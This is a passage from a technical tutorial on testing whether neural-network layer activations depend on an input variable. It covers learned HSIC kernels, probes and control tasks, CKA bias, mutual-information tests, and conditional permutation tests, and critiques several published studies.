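With a Gaussian kernel, a dependence that barely affects the distances between representations can take an enormous sample to detect. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* gives an extreme example, in which two independent normal variables become dependent when the fifteenth decimal place of one is replaced with that of the other. A test based on ordinary distances would need an impractical number of observations to detect this dependence, while a test that used only the fifteenth decimal place would need very few. Researchers rarely know in advance which function of the activations to test, but they can try to learn it from data.

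### Training a kernel for power

Xu and colleagues pass the activations through a small neural network f before comparing them:

k(z, z′) = (1 − ε) · g(f(z), f(z′)) + ε · q(z, z′)

Here g and q are Gaussian kernels, and ε is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term compares the raw activations, so the kernel stays characteristic even if f discards information. The kernel for the input variable has the same form but uses its own network. Training adjusts the networks, the bandwidths and ε together.

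The training target comes from a formula for power. For dependent variables and large n, write the standard deviation of the HSIC estimate as σ/√n and the rejection threshold as r/n. Since the estimate is then approximately normal:

power ≈ Φ(√n · HSIC/σ − r/(√n · σ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so Xu and colleagues estimate HSIC/σ on the training data and maximise it.

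Maximising HSIC can lead to a worse kernel than maximising the ratio of HSIC to its standard deviation. Suppose that with 500 pictures one kernel gives an HSIC of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another gives 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The first HSIC is larger but only one standard deviation above zero, while the second is 2.5 above. In the experiments, training on the ratio gave clearly higher power than training on HSIC for every problem compared.

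Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that ignoring r can lead to a disastrous choice of kernel. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, the revised version of the 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, disputes this, reporting that including an estimate of r made little difference on its simpler problems and reduced power on harder ones.

### Why the data must be split

Training a kernel on the pictures used for the test causes false rejections, just as choosing units by their correlation with height does. This effect can be strong. With 512 units and 500 pictures, a linear model generally has enough weights to reproduce any list of 500 heights exactly, even a random one.

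Retraining the kernel after every shuffle would solve the problem, but training took Xu and colleagues 41 minutes on one 30-dimensional problem, so 500 retrainings would take about two weeks. They instead train on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. When the variables were independent, their false rejection rates were between 0.043 and 0.062, close to the intended 0.05.

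Augmented copies of an image, or frames of one video, have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise the kernel can fit a chance pattern in one copy or frame during training, and the same pattern can reappear in the test data.

Splitting the data can leave little of it for the test. In two of their comparisons, Xu and colleagues used 70% of the data for training, 20% to decide when to stop, and 10% for the test. With 2,000 observations, their test would use 200, while a test with the median heuristic can use all 2,000.

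### Learned kernels against fixed ones

The experiments used four datasets:

- **Gaussian mixture:** This is the mixture of two Gaussian distributions described earlier. The training set had 10,000 observations for up to 30 dimensions in total and 100,000 for more.
- **Waves:** Two numbers have a joint density proportional to 1 + sin(4x) sin(4y). The training set had 5,000 observations.
- **Simulated rat:** The variables are the direction of a rat's head and the firing rates of eight grid cells, neurons that respond at regularly spaced locations. The training set had 4,000 observations.
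- **Wine:** The variables are residual sugar and a quality rating. The training set had 1,200 observations.

Overall, the learned kernel reached a power of 1 with fewer test observations than the alternatives. On the Gaussian mixture, its power stayed close to 1 at every dimension with larger test sets, but fell slightly as the dimension increased when there were only 100 test observations.

An optimised Gaussian bandwidth worked reasonably well on the waves but did poorly on the simulated rat. The rat problem is the closest of the four to testing a layer, since it pairs the activity of several units with a property of the animal's situation. The result suggests that no Gaussian kernel on the raw firing rates works well on this problem.

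In these comparisons, the learned kernel gets thousands of training observations that the median heuristic doesn't need. When Xu and colleagues gave every method the same amount of data, tests that set none aside for training outperformed some of the trained ones on small datasets, but the trained tests did better on large ones. The datasets ranged from roughly 1,000 to 15,000 observations, so there is little reason to expect an advantage from a learned kernel in a study with 500 pictures. The Gaussian mixture also had at most 50 dimensions across both variables, far fewer than a layer with 512 units.

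### Tests based on mutual information

Mutual information is also zero only under independence. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* builds tests from estimates of it that use a network called a critic, which gives each pair of a representation and a height a score f(z, v). One such estimate, InfoNCE, is:

(1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ, vᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ log[(1/n) Σⱼ exp f(zᵢ, vⱼ)]

The first term is the average score of the true pairs, T. The second penalises a critic that also gives high scores to mismatched pairs. The expected value of the whole expression never exceeds the true mutual information, so training raises it as far as possible. The second term pairs every picture with every height, so shuffling the heights doesn't change it, and only T can affect the result of the permutation test.

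Now suppose that the critic is a product, f(z, v) = a(z) b(v), and use the kernels a(z)a(z′) and b(v)b(v′) for HSIC. Then:

HSIC_b = (T − T̄)²

T̄ is the average of T over all shuffles. Both tests therefore measure how far T is from its shuffled average, except that the HSIC test also rejects when T is unusually low. Training such a critic is close to learning an HSIC kernel with one feature per variable, and the two differ mainly in their training target.

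HSIC also gives a lower bound on mutual information, which is at least half of HSIC if neither kernel exceeds 1. A true HSIC of 0.004 therefore implies at least 0.002 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) of mutual information.

For critics, training directly for power worked worse than maximising InfoNCE, the opposite of the result for HSIC. The power formula assumes a fixed threshold, but a permutation test calculates a new threshold from each sample. For an InfoNCE critic on the rat data, the correlation between T and this threshold was 98%, which cancelled much of the random variation in T when the two were compared. The paper leaves the cause open. It may be partly that adding any function of z alone to the critic leaves InfoNCE unchanged but shifts T and all its shuffled values by the same amount.

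The learned HSIC kernel was still the most reliable method overall. It also trained much faster than an InfoNCE critic. On one problem, the kernel took 41 minutes and the critic took 8 hours and 38 minutes, because the critic scores every possible pair at each step.

### A probe as a test of independence

A probe is a small model trained to predict an input variable V from a representation Z. If Z and V are independent, no function of Z can predict V better than a constant guess. Accuracy above chance on pictures the probe did not see in training is therefore evidence of dependence.

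Suppose that V records whether the object is in the upper half of the picture, which is true half the time. Under independence, a trained probe gets each of 200 held-out pictures right with probability ½. It gets 113 or more right (56.5%) with probability below 0.05, so such a result rejects independence. For unbalanced labels or other scores, a permutation test provides the threshold in one of two ways:

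- The researcher keeps the trained probe and shuffles only the held-out labels. This is fast.
- The researcher shuffles all the labels and retrains the probe each time. This is slower, but it works with cross-validation, in which every picture is held out once and used for training in the other rounds.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses retraining to test representations of brain recordings. A probe that separated patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people scored 0.836, compared with an average of 0.503 over 100 shuffles (p = 0.0099). Another probe scored 0.670 at separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, but the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106 and the p-value was 0.099.

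A probe for object height predicts a number, so it is scored by its error instead of its accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) divides the probe's error by its average error on shuffled targets and subtracts the result from 1. If the probe's error is 0.15 of the picture's height and the average error on shuffled targets is 0.25, the score is 0.4. The paper uses ten shuffles, which is enough for a rough baseline but not for a test at level 0.05, since the p-value cannot fall below 1/11.

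With linear kernels on the probe's prediction and the true height, HSIC is the squared covariance between the two. Such a probe is therefore a learned kernel with a single feature, trained to predict accurately rather than to maximize test power.

### Control tasks

A probe with many weights may succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In its control task for part-of-speech probes, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) gives each word one of 17 arbitrary labels, matching the number of real categories. A word keeps its label wherever it appears, so a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were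 more selective than multilayer probes with similar part-of-speech accuracy.

Other researchers use the term for labels shuffled between observations, so that memorising them doesn't help on new data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), average control accuracy on a two-way task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. Shuffled labels show what accuracy to expect under independence, which arbitrary labels tied to words can't show because the representation depends on the word.

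Low selectivity is hard to interpret because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the representations came from a randomly initialised model. We could build a control task for the image classifier by giving each object type an arbitrary height. A late layer usually represents object type well, so even a simple probe might do well on this task. Selectivity would then be low even if the layer also depended strongly on the real height.

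*Excess Separability* (2026) cites a related objection, that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. This weakens claims that the network represents the property in a convenient form, but it doesn't invalidate a test of independence, because a probe can recover only what the representation contains. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

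### What each method can miss

A linear probe stays at chance on the two units that determine a property only in combination. *Excess Separability* points out that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen layer. A probe with a hidden layer can detect such combinations but has more weights to learn. In *Refit the Probe*, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 in one case and lowered it from 0.572 to 0.517 in another.

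A probe of any size can miss a dependence if it is trained to predict the wrong quantity. For the unit with activation (V − ½)², heights equally far above and below ½, such as 0.2 and 0.8, are equally likely and give the same activation. A probe trained to predict height with minimum squared error therefore outputs 0.5 for every picture. A classifier trained to predict whether the height is in the top, middle or bottom third would detect the dependence, as would HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on height.

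Fixed kernels have a different weakness, because they spread their sensitivity over all the directions that contribute to distance. We can extend the earlier power calculation for 512 units to compare two cases, using 950 pictures. In the first, as before, one unit has a correlation of 0.3 with height. In the second, every unit has a correlation of about 0.013, which gives the same total of squared correlations. We train the two probes on half the pictures and run the test on the other half.

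| Test | One informative unit | 512 weakly informative units |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC with linear kernels | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probe that weights each unit by its covariance with height | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe that keeps only the most correlated unit | > 0.99 | 0.08 |

The one-unit probe does much better than HSIC if its assumption is right, but almost always fails if it is wrong. The probe that uses all the units doesn't make this assumption, but it loses more power from splitting the data than it gains from training.

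### Testing single neurons

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) tested individual neurons in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using records of emergency department visits. They paired each of its 4,608 neurons, 192 in each of 24 layers, with each of 660 diagnostic codes at three levels of detail. For each pair, they calculated the mutual information between activation and diagnosis, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. They also calculated what share of the neuron's total across all codes came from that code. They call this share selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity measured with control tasks.

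Each shuffle moves a visit's whole list of diagnoses to another visit, so related diagnoses stay together. To correct for the many comparisons, Knauer and colleagues use the largest value from each shuffle, as in the test of 32 layers. They also apply a Bonferroni correction because they use two measures. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed on both measures. One neuron in the first layer responded to disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Probes restricted to a few neurons missed the most selective pairs, so the researchers argue for searching all neurons.

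Only a small share of neurons were significant, but the others may still depend on some diagnoses. Correcting for about 3 million pairs requires strong evidence for each one, and a neuron must also be selective to pass. Testing neurons separately also misses information that only a combination of them carries. However, because the 88,287 visits in the test set came from 65,169 patients, shuffling visits individually may make the p-values too small.

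### Choosing a method

With a few hundred pictures, HSIC with a fixed or aggregated kernel is usually the safest choice because it uses all of them for the test. A simple probe can do better if the researcher has good reason to expect the information in a few units or along one high-variance direction. Learned kernels are worth considering with several thousand pictures, particularly if the layer has many irrelevant directions or no Gaussian kernel seems to suit it. If a few directions contain both most of the variance and the dependence, a fixed kernel may be enough.

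Probes suit yes-or-no properties and categories, where accuracy is easy to interpret. Kernels are more convenient for angles, texts or several properties at once, because they require only a measure of similarity between observations, not a choice of what to predict.

HSIC on a whole layer tests only whether the layer's activations depend on the input variable. A linear probe also gives a direction in activation space, although when units are correlated, many different sets of weights can predict equally well. Testing each neuron separately gives a list of units with detectable dependence, but requires a large correction for multiple tests.

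Researchers can also compare the methods on their own layer by planting a dependence of known strength, as described earlier for planning a sample. This comparison does not use the real pairing, so trying many methods this way does not raise the false rejection rate of the final test.

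## Does a larger HSIC value mean stronger dependence?

An HSIC value depends on the kernels, the units of measurement and the sample size as well as on the strength of the dependence. Even if the kernels, units and sample size match, a larger value may mean only that the dependence suits the kernels better. A larger value is therefore not necessarily a sign of more information, although researchers often treat it as one when they compare layers, models or stages of training.

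### Why raw values are hard to compare

With linear kernels, HSIC changes with the units of both variables. Measuring object height in pixels instead of as a fraction of a 224-pixel-tall picture multiplies HSIC by 224², or 50,176. A Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth avoids this, but the value still depends on the choice of bandwidth. In the earlier example where Y = X², raising both bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 reduced HSIC from 0.148 to almost zero. The estimate HSIC_b also has a positive offset that shrinks as the sample grows. Shi and colleagues found circuits with equal HSIC values but different p-values.

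### Normalised HSIC

Normalised HSIC divides HSIC by the geometric mean of each variable's HSIC with itself:

CKA(Z, V) = HSIC(Z, V) / √(HSIC(Z, Z) · HSIC(V, V))

Researchers call it centred kernel alignment (CKA) when they compare two representations, but the formula also works for a representation and an input variable. On a sample, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a list of numbers. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and any constant factor in either kernel cancels. In the four-input example with activations 0, 0, 1, 1, HSIC was 0.098 or 0.158, depending on whether the Gaussian kernel had a 2 in its denominator, but CKA is 1 in both cases.

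With linear kernels, CKA stays the same if we shift or rotate the activations, or multiply all of them by the same number. This is also true of a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth, because these changes multiply every distance by the same factor. Rescaling a single unit does change CKA. Suppose again that one of 512 independent units has a correlation of 0.3 with object height. With linear kernels, the true CKA is:

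| Standard deviations of the units | CKA |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.004 |
| Informative unit 100, all others 1 | 0.09 |
| One irrelevant unit 100, all others 1 | 0.000009 |

The layer contains exactly the same information about height in all three cases.

A representation can also determine a variable completely and still have a low CKA with it. The two-unit layer described earlier has four representations, (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, its CKA is 0.70 with a variable equal to the first unit's activation, but 0.17 with a variable that indicates whether the two units have the same activation.

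CKA also depends on how common a property is. If the share of pictures with a yes-or-no property drops from 50% to 5%, while HSIC(Z, Z) and the difference between the two groups stay the same, CKA falls by a factor of about 5 and HSIC by a factor of about 28.

### Independent layers with a CKA near 1

The usual estimate of CKA uses HSIC_b in all three places, and its bias can be extreme. Suppose two wide layers are independent of each other. Within each layer, the distances between different pictures are nearly equal, so a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth gives every pair a similarity of about 0.607. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the Gram matrix K is roughly 0.393 times the identity matrix plus 0.607 in every cell. Centring removes the constant part and leaves about 0.393H. The same happens to L, so the cosine between the two centred matrices, which is the CKA estimate,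 is close to 1.

For linear kernels and normally distributed activations, the average CKA of two independent variables is approximately:

√( m_Z / (m_Z + n) · m_V / (m_V + n) )

Here m_Z and m_V are the effective numbers of directions that carry the variance, as defined earlier. For two layers of independent units with equal variances, this gives:

| Pictures | 512 units in each layer | 4,096 units in each layer |
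|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Real layers usually have fewer effective directions. For two layers with m of about 12, the average at 500 pictures is 0.02. Object height has a single direction, which also limits the bias. When height is compared with a layer of 512 independent units at 500 pictures, the average is about 0.03, still eight times the true CKA of 0.004 in the first row of the earlier table.

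Using the unbiased estimator HSIC_u in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator corrects this bias. When two layers are independent, the corrected CKA varies around zero. For two very wide independent layers and 50 pictures, it is typically within about 0.03 of zero, whereas the uncorrected value is 0.99. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) recommend this correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Shuffling the pictures also reveals the bias, because an uncorrected CKA of 0.99 between independent layers stays at about 0.99.

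### HSIC and mutual information

HSIC and mutual information can rank dependent variables differently. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio P(Z, V) / (P(Z) · P(V)). Each of the two properties has a mutual information of 1 bit with the two-unit layer, the maximum for an evenly split yes-or-no property, but their CKA values are 0.70 and 0.17.

Mutual information also obeys the data-processing inequality, so a later layer cannot contain more information about an input variable than the earlier layer it is computed from. HSIC and CKA don't obey it. If the next layer only multiplies the informative unit by 100, CKA rises from 0.004 to 0.09 even though the layer adds no information about height.

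When the input variable is the whole image, mutual information can be infinite. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) gives this as one reason for using a form of HSIC instead. HSIC stays finite with bounded kernels because it measures something else, the extent to which images that are similar as inputs are also similar in the layer. A layer can rearrange these similarities without losing any information.

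Wu and colleagues justified HSIC by linking it to squared-loss mutual information, which is the average squared difference between the ratio above and 1. The usual estimator of this quantity fits a weight for each observation, but Wu and colleagues used a single fixed weight instead and obtained normalised HSIC minus 1. This result is never positive and squared-loss mutual information is never negative, so we can't read one value as the other.

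The normalised HSIC that Sakamoto and Sato use differs from CKA and has a closer link to the same quantity. It rescales the features of each variable so that all directions have equal variance, then adds up the squared covariances. With suitable kernels, its true value equals squared-loss mutual information, which is 1 for both properties of the layer with two units. Estimating this value is harder, because if all observations are different and both kernels are Gaussian, complete rescaling gives n − 1 for every possible pairing, dependent or not. A usable estimate has to limit the rescaling with a constant, and the result depends on that constant.

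### Layers during training

Both studies used HSIC to follow networks during training and look for the compression that earlier researchers had reported. Wu and colleagues measured HSIC between video frames and their representations, but they do not report the kernel, the number of frames in each estimate or a shuffled baseline. The fall in HSIC they saw in the reconstructing network is therefore hard to interpret, because bias alone can produce a fall. Suppose each estimate used 100 frames and linear kernels, and the pixels had 20 effective directions. If the representation's effective directions fell from 100 to 20 during training, the average CKA under independence would fall from 0.29 to 0.17.

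Sakamoto and Sato compared end-to-end training with layer-wise training, in which each layer has its own training target and receives no error signal from later layers. They estimated HSIC between the images and each layer's representation, and between the class labels and each layer's representation. They used Gaussian kernels for the images and layers and a linear kernel for the labels. They give further details of the estimate in an appendix, and they mention no shuffled baseline when discussing the results.

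In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the HSIC values for the image and the label both rose in every layer under end-to-end training. Under layer-wise training, both rose and then fell in the first layer. In the last layers of a deeper network, end-to-end training slightly reduced the value for the image while keeping the value for the label high, whereas layer-wise training reduced both. Sakamoto and Sato conclude that end-to-end training lets layers take on different roles, with compression in the middle layers and a compact, label-relevant representation at the end.

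They also tested whether a larger value was useful in itself. They changed the layer-wise training target to reward HSIC between the image and each layer. Both HSIC values then rose throughout training, as intended, but accuracy fell. As they point out, a layer that simply copies its input preserves all the information without learning anything useful.

### "Information peaks" in reasoning

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, study language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They use HSIC as an estimate of the mutual information between the model's last-layer representation at each generated token and its representation of the correct answer. They report sudden peaks at a few tokens, often words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

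The paper uses a Gaussian kernel, with a bandwidth found by searching between 50 and 400, and samples 100 mathematics problems. It doesn't explain what the n paired observations in its formula are or how many there are, and it gives no shuffled baseline. The most serious omission is what the observations are, because the correct answer is fixed within a single problem, so nothing can depend on it there. Dependence on the answer can exist only across problems, for example between the representation at the tenth token of each problem and that problem's answer. Yet the curves with the peaks are for single problems.

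The reported values don't fit the stated method either. With Gaussian kernels, trace(KHLH)/(n − 1)² cannot exceed 1, but six of the ten model averages in the paper lie between 1.3 and 4.1. The calculation must differ from the description, so it is hard to assess the finding that reasoning models have higher values than the models they were trained from.

The definition of a peak also means that most long sequences will contain some. Qian and colleagues count a value as a peak if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. About 0.35% of independent values from a normal distribution meet this definition, as do 4.8% from an exponential one. In their six reasoning models, between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks.

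Recomputing each curve with the answer to a different problem would be an easy way to add a shuffled baseline. If "Wait" still produced a peak, the peak would reflect a property of that token's representation, such as unusually large activations, rather than information about the correct answer.

Two theorems in the paper relate mutual information to the probability of a wrong answer, but they sum only the new information at each token. HSIC values computed separately for each token do not measure this, because several tokens can carry the same information.

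An experiment that doesn't rely on the size of HSIC provides stronger evidence. Qian and colleagues prevented the models from generating the peak tokens, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially. Blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. However, they don't mention matching the two groups of tokens for frequency, and blocking common words such as "So" may be more disruptive than blocking rare ones.

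### A hallucination score that follows the number of tokens

In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) use a form of HSIC to detect hallucinations, which are answers that contradict the supplied text or the facts. They expect a hallucinated answer to depend less on the prompt, so they treat a low score as a sign of hallucination.

For each answer, a keyword program selects up to 20 tokens from the prompt and the same number from the answer. The score compares the representations of the two lists at a middle layer, using a Gaussian kernel. HSIC requires paired observations, but the program chooses the lists separately, so a prompt token has no connection to the answer token in the same position. Chatterjee and colleagues report no shuffled baseline.

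The unbiased estimator needs at least four observations, and many answers are shorter than that. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore replace n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 in its formula with n. This change breaks a cancellation. If all similarities between different tokens are close to 1, the original formula gives about 0, but the modified one gives about (n − 1)/n², whatever the tokens are. The paper prints six example answers with their scores:

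| Selected tokens, n | (n − 1)/n² | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 14 (two examples) | 0.066 | 0.066 for both |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

In these examples, the number of tokens accounts for almost all of the score. Their recommended threshold of 0.12 then flags answers with one selected token or with eight or more. An answer with one token always scores zero, and they mention that this happened to the correct answer "Greece".

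The paper's results for ordinary HSIC suggest that the problem is general. For one model, the biased estimate never exceeded 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹ on either of two datasets, which is possible only if nearly all the kernel values in at least one of the two Gram matrices were close to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues preferred their modified score because the answers' scores were spread between 0 and 0.25 and it detected hallucinations better. They also found that its performance hardly changed from layer to layer, as we would expect if the score depends mostly on the number of tokens.

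The score can still be useful for detection. In one setting, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the reference answers are often short, and long answers may fail the correctness criteria more often. Comparing the score's performance with that of answer length alone would show whether the representations improve detection.

### When the size has a proved meaning

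In *H-SPLID*, Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in which the size of HSIC matters. Their method splits a classifier's representation into selected features, which the classifier uses for prediction, and ignored features. During training, it penalises HSIC between the input image and the selected features, and between the label and the ignored features. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much perturbing the input changes the prediction on average. This limit depends on the number of selected features and on HSIC between those features and the input.

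We can see why HSIC might limit sensitivity by considering a single normally distributed input X with variance σ² and a smooth prediction f(X):

cov(X, f(X)) = σ² · E[f′(X)]

The covariance is proportional to the average slope of the prediction. HSIC is built from such covariances, so a small HSIC value limits how steep the average slope can be, up to constants that depend on the kernels.

The theorem assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution cut off at a fixed radius, which real photographs do not. It also assumes that one limit bounds the size of all functions in each kernel's function space. This is impossible if the space contains every multiple of each function, so we have to read the assumption as restricting the functions to a certain size. The theorem shows that a small HSIC limits a network's sensitivity, but not that a network with a large HSIC is sensitive. It also applies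 to the true HSIC, whereas training uses the biased estimate, which the paper calls unbiased.

Miklautz and colleagues tested networks on classifying the left digit in pictures of two digits. When they altered the right digit to mislead the network, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.86% to 31.76%, while accuracy with their method fell from 97.14% to 87.46%. Besides using HSIC penalties, their method groups the features of each class more tightly and selects features during training, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalties.

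### Reporting size and significance

The cosmology study by Sun and colleagues is a good example of reporting, because it gives CKA for the size of each dependence and a permutation p-value for its significance. Its pairs are also clear, since each simulated spectrum gives one value of the learned number and one of the parameter.

A complete report on a layer and object height would also include the number of pictures, the kernels and bandwidths, the estimator, and the average CKA after shuffling. Suppose 500 pictures and a layer of 512 units give an uncorrected CKA of 0.040, an average of 0.032 over 199 shuffles, and a p-value of 0.005. The p-value is strong evidence that the layer depends on height, but the shuffled average shows that most of the 0.040 is bias.

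## Does the representation follow the variable itself or something correlated with it?

A test can give very strong evidence that a layer depends on object height even if no unit in the layer responds to height. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures of kites and cups, with the kites spread evenly over the upper half of the picture and the cups over the lower half. A unit that is 1 for every kite and 0 for every cup has a correlation of 0.87 with height, although it responds only to the type of object. Because type is a confounder, we have to hold it fixed and test for any remaining dependence to find out whether the layer follows height itself.

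### Seven patterns and one filter

Reimers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple network, which they trained to tell a box from a cross using 10,000 noisy images they had generated. The network slides a single six-pixel filter over each image and bases its score on the strongest response. It can therefore detect only one small pattern, which the researchers could read from the filter's weights.

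Seven patterns of this size appear in every image of one class and in none of the other, so any one of them can separate the classes. Reimers and colleagues correlated how strongly each pattern appears in an image with the network's output. The squared correlation was 1.000 for the pattern in the filter and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the other six. All seven seem relevant because the class determines both which patterns are present and what the network outputs.

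The researchers then held the class fixed using partial correlation, which removes the part of each variable that the class predicts and correlates what is left. This was enough here because the relationships were linear. The p-value was 0.000 for the pattern in the filter and between 0.384 and 0.980 for the other patterns. Within a class, the images differ only in their pixel noise, and the output follows the effect of that noise on one pattern.

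### The common cause argument

Reimers and colleagues justify this approach with Reichenbach's common cause principle, according to which two dependent variables always have a common cause, which may be one of the two variables themselves. If a feature and a network's prediction are dependent, there are three possible explanations:

- The prediction influences the feature. This is impossible, because the network computes its prediction only after the image exists.
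- A third variable influences both.
- The feature influences the prediction.

Reimers and colleagues use a causal graph of supervised learning to address the possibility that a third variable influences both the feature and the prediction. In this graph, the true label determines the distribution of the feature, of all other features and of the training set. The training set determines the weights, and the weights and some of the features determine the prediction. The label is therefore the only variable that can influence both the feature and the prediction. If the two are still dependent when the label is fixed, Reimers and colleagues conclude that the feature causes the prediction. The same reasoning would apply to a layer's activations, because the network also computes them after the image exists.

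### Shuffling within label groups

A permutation test can hold the label fixed by shuffling only among pictures with the same label. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) describe a test of this kind, conditional HSIC, in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*. For a layer and object height, it works as follows:

1. Compute a conditional version of HSIC, which first removes from the features of the representation and the height whatever the label predicts. If there are only a few labels, a simpler choice is to compute ordinary HSIC within each label group and add up the values.
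2. Shuffle the heights among the kites, separately among the cups, and so on for every label. Compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times and calculate the p-value as usual. Penzel and colleagues reject conditional independence if it is below 0.01.

The test is valid for the same reason as an ordinary permutation test, with the reasoning applied within each label group. In the example with kites and cups, the unit's activation is constant within each group, so the within-group HSIC is zero before and after every shuffle, and the p-value is 1.

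Conditioning on the label leaves fewer ways to shuffle, because values can only be swapped between inputs with the same label. With eight inputs, half with V = 0 and half with V = 1, and a unit whose activation always equals V, the ordinary permutation test gave p = 2/70. Suppose these inputs belong to two label groups, each with two 0s and two 1s. Shuffling within the groups allows only 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements, and in four of them the summed HSIC is as large as the observed value, so p is 1/9. A collection with 80 labels and 500 pictures has about six pictures per label, which leaves little data for finding dependence within a group.

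### Photographs, birds and skin lesions

For real images, Reimers and colleagues used RCoT, the randomized conditional correlation test, which is a conditional kernel test that saves time by using random features. They applied it at level 0.001 to two classifiers that name all the objects in a photograph, ML-GCN and SRN. An object has a position only in pictures that contain it, so fixing its label means testing within those pictures. The table gives the number of MS COCO's 80 classes for which the test found a dependence, including the position counts mentioned earlier:

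| Property of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Upper or lower half | 25 | 32 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Direction from the picture's centre | 24 | 31 |

Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN because its scores depend on position for fewer classes, although the difference for vertical position is only three classes. The gap between vertical and horizontal position could come from training with left-right flips, but it could also arise because backgrounds and apparent sizes change systematically from the bottom of a picture to the top, and much less from left to right.

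Toasters and hairdryers were among the seven classes for which ML-GCN's score showed no dependence on area. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise these objects from their surroundings. But each appears in fewer than 75 pictures, compared with an average of 1,267 per class. At significance level 0.001, a simple correlation test rejects zero correlation only if the sample correlation is at least about 0.38 with 75 pictures, compared with 0.09 with 1,267.

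The second study used 120 photographs of white-crowned and white-throated sparrows, which differ mainly in the yellow patches near their eyes and their white throat markings. Reimers and colleagues tested whether a classifier's output depended on the area or colour of either marking, given the species, and obtained p-values between 0.330 and 0.446. They conclude that the classifier doesn't use these markings. But a classifier that only detected whether any yellow was present could give the same score to every bird with yellow patches. Its output would then not vary with patch area within a species, so the test would find no dependence even though the patches determined every decision. Conditioning on the label can therefore hide a feature that the classifier relies on, particularly one that defines the class.

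In the third study, the feature was the symmetry of a skin lesion's outline. With the diagnosis fixed, the p-value was 0.632 for the classifier's melanoma score and 0.022 for its score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The second result would just pass a Bonferroni correction for two tests, whose threshold is 0.025. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses symmetry to recognise seborrheic keratosis but not melanoma. However, lesions with the same diagnosis also differ in area, colour and border length, any of which could be related to symmetry and influence the score.

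### Common causes that the label doesn't fix

Conditioning on the label removes only the confounding due to the label. The causal graph is drawn on the assumption that there is no other kind, since it divides the image's features into the one under study and those independent of it given the label. It therefore leaves out features such as object size, which may be correlated with height even among pictures of the same type of object.

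In photographs of cows in a field, cows farther from the camera look smaller and usually appear higher in the picture. Suppose that this gives a cow's size in the picture and its vertical position a correlation of magnitude 0.3. A unit whose activation equals that size then has the same correlation with vertical position, and a linear test on 500 cows would almost certainly reject independence. Fixing the label at "cow" doesn't remove this dependence, because distance from the camera still affects both size and position. Subtypes can have the same effect, since the label "dog" includes breeds that people photograph in different places and from different angles.

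Reimers and colleagues tested area and position separately on MS COCO. If a classifier's score responds to area, and area is related to vertical position within a class, the test can reject independence for vertical position as well. Telling the two apart would require testing vertical position with both the label and the area fixed.

Penzel and colleagues found a dependence that isn't causal. They trained two networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, using more than 33,000 images from a public archive, and tested whether the networks' outputs depended on each of twelve features, given the diagnosis. According to the tests, both networks' outputs depended on the image's identification number in the archive. The networks never receive this number, so changing it would not change any prediction. But the archive numbers its images consecutively, so the number indicates which dataset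 an image came from. Images from different datasets can differ in many ways that affect the output, even when the diagnosis is the same.

The identification number would count as a cause of the prediction under the common cause argument. Penzel and colleagues' claim is more cautious than the earlier paper's. They say the method can show whether the prediction uses information contained in a feature, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction.

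### Following features during training

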